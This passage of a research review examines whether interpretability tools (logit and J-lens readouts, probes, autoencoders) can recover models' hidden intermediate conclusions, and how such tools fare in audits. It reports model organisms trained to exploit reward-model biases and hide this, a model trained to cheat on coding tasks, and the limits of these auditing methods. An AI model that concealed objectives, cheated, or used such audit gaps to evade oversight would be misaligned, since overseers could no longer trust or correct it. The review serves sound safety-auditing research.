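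They then kept only the numbers in the two-fact lists. Sonnet's recovery fell from 82.3% to 36.4% on DeepSeek and from 90.0% to 73.1% on Kimi, about the same as with no judge. The judge therefore helps by using words such as "boron" to choose among the numbers. This also explains why it adds nothing on the equations, where the variables have nonsense names.

In the third control, Brauer and colleagues kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Recovery fell to 39.2% on DeepSeek and 28.2% on Kimi. They conclude that the judge selects candidates from the list rather than generating them.

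That claim seems too strong, because even without the correct numbers in the list, Sonnet named both in 39% of the DeepSeek cases, slightly more often than the pipeline found them without a judge. Some number words, such as the Chinese expression for "number five", may have survived the replacement. But Sonnet can also recall the periodic table, so it could have supplied the atomic numbers itself.

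This matters because the question names the elements. If the list contains "tungsten", the model may only have carried the word over from the prompt. If a judge then answers "74", the judge has done the step that the auditor wanted to find in the model. An activation oracle can make the same mistake.

The rate without a judge avoids this problem, but probably understates what the activations contain. In the DeepSeek cases where the top two numbers missed at least one of the facts, the first fact was still in the list 92.5% of the time and the second 77% of the time. When the second fact was in the list, its median rank among the numbers was third. So in many of these cases, the judge could have chosen a number that the pipeline had found.

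An auditor could run the third control on a real finding by deleting every token that states the reported conclusion and asking the judge again. If the same conclusion comes back, the judge may be inferring it from the surrounding words.

### Whether the model uses what the filler holds

To test whether the answer depends on the vectors the model stores at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues copied those vectors from one question to another.

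For example, suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93, which is 162. If the researchers copy the filler vectors from the Mozart question into the Elizabeth question, the model should become more likely to answer 128. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and it became the top answer in 13% of cases.

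The equations gave a similar result. The first question's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th, and the transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases. But the new answer matched the first question's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes look more like the result of damage than a clean replacement.

These success rates are much lower than the 54% to 70% in Anthropic's experiments with bridge entities. The comparison is rough, partly because the model can still read the second question directly in the prompt. A transplant is also a less specific test than swapping "spider" for "ant", because it moves everything stored at the filler positions, perhaps including a finished answer of 128. These results therefore show that the filler influences the answer, but not that the model used the 35.

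A finer test on two-fact addition used pairs of questions with the same second element but different first elements. With 50 dots, there were 53 filler positions, and the first atomic number was readable with the logit lens at 12 of them. Copying all 53 moved the answer to the first question up by 70 places. Copying only those 12 moved it up by 65, while copying the other 41 moved it up by 12. For the second element, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect. The positions where a fact is readable with the logit lens are therefore mostly the ones that matter for that fact, although copying them also moves everything else stored there.

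### Both facts and no sum

An auditor can also run the pipeline on wrong answers. With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 got 756 of 1,000 two-fact questions wrong. The two atomic numbers were the top two numbers in 55% of those cases, compared with 34% when the answer was right. On Kimi K2, the figures were 82% for wrong answers and 72% for right ones.

The correct sum showed the opposite pattern. On DeepSeek, it was in the top two for 22% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and on Kimi for 11% and 0.7%. Brauer and colleagues infer that the models usually recalled both facts and then failed to add them. The facts may rank higher in wrong answers because the sum isn't there to push them down.

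This resembles what Biran and colleagues found in two-hop questions, where the bridge was often readable even when the model answered incorrectly. But the researchers searched only for the correct sum. If a model recalled 74 and 6 and added them to get 82, its activations might contain 82 instead of 80. Failing to find 80 therefore doesn't show whether the model failed to add the numbers or added them incorrectly.

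Failed recall seems to explain more of the errors when the model had to find a capital. Without a judge, the pipeline recovered the right capital 58% of the time on both DeepSeek and Kimi when the answer was correct, but only 48% on DeepSeek and 42% on Kimi when it was wrong. An auditor could use this kind of difference to find where a calculation went wrong, but only after working out the correct steps independently.

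### Models that reason in vectors

A model that uses filler still receives ordinary tokens as input, while a latent reasoning model can receive its own vectors. After reading the question, it feeds the vector from its final layer back in as the next input, without choosing a word. It does this a fixed number of times, then writes its answer. Unlike this method, Astra's looped design doesn't add a series of vectors that later positions can read.

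*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two methods for training these models, Coconut and CODI. Both use written solutions as training data. Coconut gradually replaces the written steps with vectors, while CODI trains the model to match the internal state it would have reached by writing the steps out. The study applied each method to two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, with six reasoning vectors per question.

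Before decoding the vectors, the researchers checked whether the models needed them. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when all six vectors were removed. Replacing each vector with an average from other questions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. An auditor who decoded a plausible argument from these vectors would have been explaining an answer the model could reach without them. On school maths problems, the same replacement reduced accuracy by between 6 and 32 points, so the researchers limited their decoding to maths.

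The first method, a backtracking search, looks for a solution that is already known. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Starting from 70, the search works backwards through the vectors and checks whether 30 and 40 appear among the top ten tokens, and whether the numbers that produce them appear earlier. It succeeds only if it finds every step in a possible order.

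For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the search found the standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the search could also take starting numbers directly from the question. For the other three models, the search reached 65% to 71% under the same conditions, but only 8% to 17% when it could not take numbers from the question. These models seem to store their intermediate results in the vectors without copying the starting numbers there, as one might expect, since they can still read the question.

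The search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered problems. When the researchers tried five solutions taken from other problems, it found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. The large amount of numbers in the top-ten lists therefore can't by itself explain the search's success.

The search can also miss a valid method that isn't on its list. In one problem, three people have 36, 40 and 46 crabs. The standard solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The vectors contained 36 and 46 but not 76, as expected if the model added all three numbers at once. The search counted this as a failure.

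### Working forwards to an unknown solution

Like most two-hop studies, the backtracking search needs the solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining, that proposes steps and tests them by editing the question.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. At one of the vectors, the highest-ranked whole number is 17. The program assumes this is the result of a step and looks for ways to make 17 from the numbers available at that point. It finds 22 − 5, which is Izzy's total, and 5 + 22 − 10, which makes no sense in the problem.

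Editing the question can distinguish between these two explanations. If Ali has 23 medals instead of 22, both steps give 18, and the vector shows 18. If Izzy has 6 fewer instead of 5, the correct step gives 16 and the nonsensical one gives 18, and the vector shows 16. If the 10 becomes 20, the nonsensical step gives 7, but the vector still shows 17.

The program tests each proposed step with three edits, then works backwards from the answer to link the steps into a complete solution. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, it found a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% when each had to pass two, and 67% when each had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the safest, since 5 + 22 − 10, which was not a genuine step, also passed one test. But requiring all three tests will exclude some genuine steps, because a small edit can make the model change its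 method or miscalculate.

The method found verified solutions less often for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that models may be more likely to make mistakes when they skip steps. If so, an auditor could treat a missing solution as a warning that the answer may be wrong, although the method might also have failed.

The share of verified solutions also varied between models. It was up to 49 percentage points lower for the Coconut version of Llama than for the Coconut version of GPT-2, while the two CODI models differed by no more than 8 points.

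Verifying a step does not prove that the model used it. When the question is edited, the number in the vector changes as the step predicts, but the model might calculate the answer in another way. Showing that it uses the number would require changing the vector while leaving the question the same. For this reason, Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their solutions as plausible hypotheses. They also warn that both types of model learned from written solutions, which may have made the models' vectors unusually easy to read as words.

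### Which steps remain readable

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did change the activations. They trained a tiny CODI model, with only three layers, on calculations where each result depends on the one before:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

The first result, s₁, is the first input, and "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the model has to calculate 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, then 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, which leaves a remainder of 23. The 37 plays the same role as the bridge entity in a two-hop question.

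In calculations of this length, the logit lens could read the bridge value at all six reasoning vectors. The researchers then changed the second input, here the 9, and tried to repair the answer by restoring activations from the original run, one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker that opens the reasoning repaired every answer. Restoring them at the first vector repaired about 80% of answers and at the second about 70%, but restoring them at later vectors repaired none.

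The 37 could still be read at positions where restoring it no longer made a difference. The later copies may still have been useful, because the model could have relied on the earlier positions, which still held the wrong value. But an auditor who finds 37 in six vectors can't conclude from this that the model used all six copies.

When the calculation had three steps, both intermediate values were readable. With four or more steps, usually only the last intermediate value was readable, and sometimes the last two. An auditor would see the number the model used to calculate its answer, but not how it had reached that number. Adding more reasoning vectors did not reliably make the earlier values readable.

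Liang and Pan think the model compresses the calculation because it doesn't always need the full history. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so many different earlier values lead to the same result. If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no step loses information in this way. With 41, the intermediate values disappeared from the readout. But the model's accuracy was only 9% with 41, compared with 44% with 50, so the values may have been missing because it hadn't learned the calculation.

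### What the decoders had to work with

None of the methods started from nothing, even when they didn't need the hidden values in advance.

| Method | Needs the hidden values? | What else the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Filler pipeline without a judge | No | Many prompts in one format, and whether the value is a number or a name |
| Filler pipeline with a judge | No | The same prompts, and whether to report one number, two numbers or a concept |
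| Backtracking search | Yes, as complete solutions | The numbers in the question |
| Forward chaining | No | A small set of arithmetic operations, and edited versions of each question |
| Liang and Pan's readings | Yes, at every step | An exact rule for calculating each value |

Telling the judge what type of answer to look for can improve recovery. On the letter task, Brauer and colleagues normally asked the judge what person, place, object or concept the model was thinking about. When they asked which city it was, recovery of capitals rose by up to 13 points for Haiku and 11 for Sonnet. An auditor with a specific suspicion could also ask a narrower question, but would need to check that the judge wasn't simply agreeing with the suspicion.

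Forward chaining depends even more on the type of problem. The numbers in the problem must each fit into a single token, and they must all be different so that the program can tell which one to edit. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems met these conditions. Each step must also depend on something in the prompt. If the model relied entirely on its own knowledge for a step, as it might when recalling two atomic numbers, the program couldn't verify that step because the question would contain no number to change.

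An auditor also could not be sure that a hidden conclusion exists. Brauer and colleagues always gave the judge a list from a question that had a hidden value. They allowed the judge to decline to answer, but did not test how often it would name a conclusion when the model had not reached one. An auditor who runs the pipeline on thousands of ordinary conversations would need that figure, because even a low false alarm rate could produce more false findings than real ones.

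Edited prompts are probably the easiest part of these methods to use in an audit. If the pipeline returns "fictional" while a model reads a staged blackmail scenario, the auditor can replace the least realistic details and see whether the word drops down the list. But the auditor can't predict how far "fictional" should fall when an invented company gets a more believable name, whereas in arithmetic they can calculate exactly which number should replace 17 when 5 becomes 6.

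## Do the results carry over to longer chains and to conclusions with no single name?

Texas is among the easiest hidden conclusions to find because it is the only intermediate step the model needs, it has a short name, nobody disputes that it is the right step, and it has to come before the capital. A conclusion that matters in an audit may have none of these features.

Researchers have studied several kinds of inference that lack one or more of these advantages. The evidence is still fairly good for longer chains, as long as each step has a name. It is much weaker for properties that only a trained probe can detect, and for conclusions whose meaning depends on how several concepts fit together.

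### More than one intermediate

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which has two intermediates, 21 and 42, and the answer 49. None of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts in the first third of the model. They then rose through the rankings together, perhaps only because the model was preparing to process numbers. Their rankings separated at around layer 71, on the scale from 0 to 100. The first intermediate, 21, reached the top first, 42 reached it about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

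Liu and colleagues showed, using two-hop questions, that the order of a readout can be misleading. But here the researchers also patched activations at different depths and found that the model's calculation depended on the same depths the lens had identified.

A model can do arithmetic while it writes about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens returned "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

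These are favourable examples. Nanda's team could not replicate the arithmetic results on Qwen. In Liang and Pan's tiny model, usually only the last intermediate was readable when the calculation had four or more steps. So an auditor who finds 42 can't assume 21 would be readable too.

The most controlled evidence on longer chains of facts comes from *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, such as that Jennifer's instructor is Robert. The training data also included some questions that chained two, three or four of these facts, and the researchers tested the models on questions that were not in that data.

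The models learned to answer almost perfectly, but longer chains took far more training questions. Two hops took about 20,000, three hops 200,000 and four hops 2 million, mainly because the number of possible combinations grows with each hop. With 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", there are 400 ways to combine two and 160,000 ways to combine four. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops too. Teaching shorter chains first cut the four-hop requirement from 2 million to 100,000. Ordinary text contains few four-step questions with answers, which may help explain why the models Greenblatt tested failed at four hops.

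The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each hop. In the four-hop model, the probes could read all three bridge entities and the answer at the last token before the answer, but not consistently anywhere else. This is partly because the questions name the starting person near the end, which leaves only a few tokens where the model could compute the steps. In the pretrained models that Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge was usually readable earlier, at the end of its description. An auditor who reads only one position could therefore miss steps that are readable at another.

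The researchers then replaced the last token's activation, one layer at a time, with an activation from a question that differed in only one step. Changing the first bridge mattered most in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third, and changing later steps mattered in deeper layers. So the model used the intermediates in order.

They also prove a limit on how many facts a model can chain. For some sets of relations, if the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question names, then

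L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each number, d the width of the residual stream and H the number of attention heads per layer. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so this limit would allow a single layer to handle four hops. The evidence that these models work one step at a time comes from the interventions, not from the theorem.

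### Plans

A plan is an intermediate conclusion about something the model has not done yet. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations*, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead.

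The most informative result is that the word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", which suits the new ending, "light". This is what one would expect if Sonnet was using the planned rhyme to write the line. If the swap had only made Sonnet more likely to say "light", there would have been no reason for the earlier word to change.

Still, a rhyme is a convenient plan to study because it is a single word that the model is about to write, which is what the J-lens is designed to detect. The auditor could also learn the plan by waiting for the end of the line. But a plan to behave well until nobody is checking doesn't end in a particular word, and the model would never need to write it down.

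Another experiment comes a little closer to this. The prompt gave Sonnet a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. Sonnet had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with a single letter. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the answer in both cases. The conclusion here is a strategy that Sonnet never wrote down, but the prompt had named both options, so Sonnet didn't have to come up with the strategy itself.

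### Judgements drawn from many clues

"Dallas" is enough to identify Texas, but a diagnosis usually depends on several findings together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When they asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances.

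These findings point to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. The attribution graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, which received input from features for the patient's symptoms and contributed to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis involving the bile ducts or gallbladder. If the suppression had simply damaged the model, it would have been less likely to produce a sensible question about a different illness.

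This is good evidence that a model can represent and use a judgement based on many clues. But the judgement still had a name and a textbook answer, so the researchers knew which features to look for.

Judgements in ordinary text are less clear-cut. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position while Sonnet read a range of documents, most of its predictions changed little. The ones that did change often depended on a judgement about the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech, or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases, Sonnet's new predictions were plausible but more generic. The removed directions often included some for words related to the missing judgement, but because the researchers removed ten directions together, these examples don't show which of them mattered.

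As in the line-length task, a model can also use a judgement that never appears in the readout. The researchers showed Sonnet a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens readouts. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. They got a similar result with the past tense. A conclusion can therefore have a single name and still be missing from the readout. An auditor might be able to make it appear by asking about it, but the readout would then come from a different task.

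### Can a probe find a conclusion that the model never reached?

A ranked list of words doesn't help much with some abstract properties, so researchers look for them with probes. One such property is logical validity, which means that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava report in *When decodability is not enough* (2026) that probes can decode validity from five open models, although the models' answers about validity are close to chance.

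This could mean that the models compute whether an argument is valid but don't use the result when they answer. It could also mean that they never compute it, and the probe learns to do so from the labels in its training data. Decoding accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rule "If it rains, the match is off" shows how a probe might do this. Four arguments can follow from it:

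| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | The match is off | Yes |
| It is not raining | The match is not off | No |
| The match is off | It is raining | No |
| The match is not off | It is not raining | Yes |

Suppose the activation encodes only whether the second premise is about the rain or the match, and whether it contains "not". A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these features, and no choice of weights classifies all four cases correctly, because validity depends on how the features combine. But if the activation also has a distinct pattern for each of the four wordings, the probe can learn which two patterns are labelled "valid". It would then classify validity correctly even though the model had represented only the wording.

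*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses a test set that makes such shortcuts harder. Its more than 10,000 items combine eight forms of argument with 48 subjects, 14 families of wording and two vocabularies. Valid and invalid arguments are equally common whether or not the second half of the rule is negative, so a negative there is no clue to validity. Some tests use subjects that were not used to fit the method.

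Other models are much better at judging validity. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models judged validity correctly 81% to 91% of the time without written steps. With written steps, all ten models tested scored above 89%. But the directions for validity and plausibility in the models' activations were closely aligned. Pushing activations towards "plausible" made the models more likely to call an argument valid, and the validity direction affected plausibility judgements in the same way. These directions can therefore influence the answer, but a probe for validity may partly measure whether the conclusion sounds true.

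Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why high accuracy doesn't rule this out. Suppose T is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and N scores the food the same way. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe gives good service 1 or 1.5 and bad service 0 or 0.5, so both probes separate good service from bad perfectly, even though the second also responds to the food.

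Klein found the same problem in real probes. When food and service agreed in 90% of the training reviews, several probes on Qwen2.5-7B were about equally accurate at detecting praise for the service. Rewriting only the comments about food moved the probes' scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. The effect was much smaller when food and service were unrelated in the training data. Klein recommends naming the features a probe is likely to confuse with its target, then editing the text to change only those features.

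It is also useful to compare a probe with a simple classifier that reads only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would get a logic question right from its activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of its response. The probe scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 76% of the time. A classifier that used only the words did so 64% of the time, so the activations added some information, but much of the signal was already in the text.

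In *Before the Choice* (2026), the model could choose competently between two actions, but a probe of its activations correctly decoded an intermediate step of the rejected action only 2% of the time. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice was right 19.5% of the time. Comparing the probe only with chance would not have shown that the baseline was more accurate.

A probe that works on one kind of problem may fail on another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the directions for correct answers were nearly at right angles across different tasks. An auditor who validates a probe for "this is wrong" on trivia would therefore need to test it again before using it on a different task, for example a plan to move money.

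Interventions on abstract properties have had mixed results. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) moved the representation of a premise along a direction for truth. This also moved the representation of a sentence that followed from the premise or contradicted it, which suggests that the models used the direction in their inferences. But irrelevant context often affected the probes too.

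In *Representation Without Control* (2026), by contrast, a probe on Gemma could read the property of interest, but changing that property did not steer the model's behaviour as expected. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* used strings of balanced brackets, where the correct structure is always known. The models' activations encoded how deeply nested each bracket was, how far apart brackets were, and which bracket had to close next, but these signals played different causal roles.

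### Who deceives whom?

Even an accurate list of words can leave out the part of a conclusion that matters most. Suppose an auditor finds "Anna", "Boris" and "deceive". Anna might be deceiving Boris, or Boris might be deceiving Anna. The J-space describes an activation as a sum of word directions, such as

0.6 v_Anna + 0.6 v_Boris + 0.8 v_deceive

A sum has no order, so it fits both possibilities equally well. Other parts of the model's activations may encode who is deceiving whom, but the list doesn't show it. Reading several token positions might help, although "deceive" could appear at Anna's name whether she was the deceiver or the victim.

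Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, try to recover these links. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their probes aim to return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) instead of four unconnected words. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but the text states these facts, and an auditor wants conclusions the model has drawn itself. The example is also easier than deception because one word in each pair names a person and the other a job, which makes their roles clear. Deception links two people, so the probe would also have to recover who deceived whom.

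A list doesn't show the model's attitude to an idea either. According to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, Chalmers argues that finding the concept "war" in a system is not enough, because the system might believe that a war is happening or might be trying to start one. He proposes logging the system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as a goal to win a chess game and a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain move will win it. He accepts that a complete log is impossible in practice.

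Confidence may be especially hard to recover. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, where J-lens readouts start to be meaningful, the activation was usually close to the one for either country alone. So a clear reading of "France" at that depth doesn't mean the evidence for France was clear.

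A natural-language autoencoder could output the sentence "Anna deceived Boris." But English grammar makes it hard to write such a sentence without specifying who deceived whom, so the output may name a deceiver even when the activation doesn't determine which of them it was.

The J-lens also seems limited in how many separate ideas it can show at once. To measure this limit, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet lists of 80 words and took a reading at every comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any layer where readouts were meaningful. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words Sonnet had read so far were present at a time, and older words dropped out as new ones arrived. Only one or two were present at any single layer.

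With related words, though, the readout contained nearly all 80 animals on the list after the first few, including those Sonnet had not yet reached. After the single word "shark", it contained "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared almost immediately.

The limit of six may not apply to tasks that require the model to remember every item, which this test did not. But a complicated conclusion, such as "Anna will deceive Boris if the auditor leaves before Friday", could easily contain more ideas than a single reading shows. The animal lists show that a specific word may appear only because the model is representing something related to it. An auditor who finds "blackmail" should consider whether the model has concluded something about blackmail in particular or is representing a broader idea such as crime or coercion.

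### How much do two-hop results tell an auditor about other conclusions?

Two-hop results would carry over to many other conclusions if models represented all of them in the same format. Reading "Texas" would then test whether a tool can read that format, and a tool that can should also work when the model reaches a more worrying conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that J-lens directions have a special role in passing information around the model. The J-lens detected the planned rhyme, the steps in the sum and the choice to repeat or switch without being trained on those tasks. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in the model's middle layers, the part that processes each token position separately amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads seems to carry J-space content between positions. When the researchers disabled those heads,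 the rate at which the model reported a planted word fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

The argument against this is that two-hop questions suit the method unusually well. The researchers chose intermediate conclusions that fit into one token, and swaps worked much better for countries than for small numbers. The part-of-speech and line-length experiments also show that a model can use information without putting it into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space if it is sufficiently practised.

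The shared-format argument seems convincing for a conclusion that an existing word can name and that the model needs to carry from one operation to another. It gives much less reason to expect success with habits, or with conclusions that depend on who did what to whom. "This is a test" could belong in either group, because a model might use that thought to reason about what to do, or might have learned to behave differently around certain clues without ever forming it.

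The table below lists kinds of inference, roughly from best supported to least. "Strong" means researchers tested many examples with a suitable control, and "some" means the evidence is mixed or comes from a few examples.

| Type of inference | Evidence that it is readable | Evidence that the model uses it | Was there a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop fact | Strong | Strong: replacing the bridge often changes the answer to match | Yes |
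| Four-hop chain in small models trained for it | Strong, with a probe for each step | Strong: each step matters at a different depth | Yes, for every step |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Some: clear in Claude, but not replicated on Qwen | Some: patching supports the order, but number words swap poorly | Yes, for every step |
| Choice to repeat or switch | Some | Some: swapping the strategies reverses the answer | Yes |
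| Planned rhyme | Some: clear in Claude, but not replicated on Qwen | Some: a swap changes earlier words in the line | The model writes the word later |
| Medical diagnosis | Some | Some: suppressing it leads to a question about another illness | Yes |
| Topic or setting of a text | Some | Weak: the researchers removed ten directions together | Only the researchers' reading of the text |
| Logical validity | Some, but probes may detect wording or plausibility | Some: steering changes judgements, but also affects plausibility | Yes |
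| Part of speech or line length | Readable mainly when the task asks for it | The model uses the information even when the J-lens doesn't show it | Yes |
| Who did what to whom | Weak: word lists leave out the roles | None for unstated conclusions | Only for facts stated in the text |

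## What have audits of whole models found by reading unspoken conclusions?

In models that researchers trained to hide an objective, decoding tools have returned words that fit the objective, even on unrelated prompts. In production models, readings have suggested explanations for odd behaviour, and one led Anthropic to faulty training data. There is much less evidence that a reading can show what a production model intends to do. Nobody knows the model's actual intentions in those cases, and words like "fake" can appear for innocent reasons.

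### A model with a planted secret

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a hidden trait so they can test whether an audit finds it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a well-known one that Marks and colleagues built in 2025. Some of the model's training documents discussed an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was.

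Human teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing what to look for. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark for auditing methods.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the J-lens to this model at the start of its answers and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 tokens. These words appeared consistently on prompts that asked for a recipe, asked about the model itself, or were unrelated to any of the biases, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens found neither word, even in the model with the objective.

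Multiplying 17 by 23 doesn't require thinking about reward models, so "reward" is not an intermediate step here, as Texas is on the way to Austin. It looks more like a standing trait, which the model represents whatever the prompt. A standing trait is easier to find than a passing conclusion because almost any prompt will reveal it. But finding it doesn't show that it influenced a particular answer.

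The researchers also knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out from more common entries such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Nanda was still very impressed that the J-lens brought up such unexpected words, since finding this objective had taken many researchers a while. He questions how far the result extends to ordinary models, because this kind of training can make a model represent its narrow training topic all the time.

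### Learning to cheat, or reading about it?

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model organism that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They compared four versions:

- a baseline without the special training
- a version fine-tuned on documents that described ways to cheat
- a version that had then practised on coding tasks, learned to cheat often, and become misaligned in other ways too
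- a version that had also received safety training, which fixed its behaviour in chat but not in longer coding tasks.

The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the top ten tokens across the middle layers. The versions differed most clearly when the researchers made the answer begin with "I" and read the activation at that word. The baseline showed essentially none of the words, while the other three versions showed many, even when the user only wanted a function to check credit-card numbers. None of the versions showed the signal on prompts unrelated to coding.

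The baseline makes it unlikely that the words came from the prompts. But the words were already common in the second version, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. So the count may partly measure an association between coding and cheating. The count rose after the coding practice and fell somewhat after the safety training, which suggests that it also tracks the model's behaviour. The researchers did not test whether removing these directions would stop the cheating.

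Gurnee and colleagues describe the reading on the credit-card prompt as a representation of deceptive intent. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache take findings like this as signs of covert deliberation. That interpretation seems too strong for a signal that appears before the model has practised cheating. Nanda wasn't particularly impressed either, but for a different reason. He suspects that this sort of broad misalignment has its own prominent direction and is easy to detect.

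### Can an automated auditor find the secret?

An auditor also has to decide which prompts to try and which readings to pursue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with the reward-model secret. Depending on the run, Sonnet could talk to the model, search its training data, or read its activations with a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder. Sonnet succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits matched documented biases in reward models.

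In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model but failed with one trained without them. The successful autoencoder might therefore have been little more than a way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by training both kinds of autoencoder on general text.

The natural-language autoencoder let the auditor find the secret without access to the training data. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

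Several details make this test easier than a real audit. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its output mentioned individual biases but not reward models. They also adapted an existing grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from activations, because they thought the original gave such evidence too little weight. That change may be fair, but it favours the tools they were testing.

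The natural-language autoencoder also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had some knowledge of the invented study. A developer could start from a copy in a real audit too, and the tool could help uncover the secret regardless of where it got the information. But to claim that the model was representing the study while it wrote the recipe, the auditor would have to rule out that the tool drew on its own knowledge of the study.

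When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so reading activations with the natural-language autoencoder gave no benefit. The autoencoder mainly helped the auditor connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of individual habits it found.

Results from one model organism may not apply to others, so *AuditBench* covers many hidden behaviours and several ways of training them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) explains that developers of these models first train in a quirk and then train the model to conceal it. Without the second stage, an auditor could often discover the quirk by asking the model about it.

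However, a model trained to have a trait may not show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria fixed in advance. On prompts meant to trigger its planted behaviour, a model had to show that behaviour more than half the time, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Seven models passed. The other six might have passed with different prompts, but if a tool finds nothing in one of them, that doesn't necessarily mean the tool is flawed.

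### Explaining what production models did

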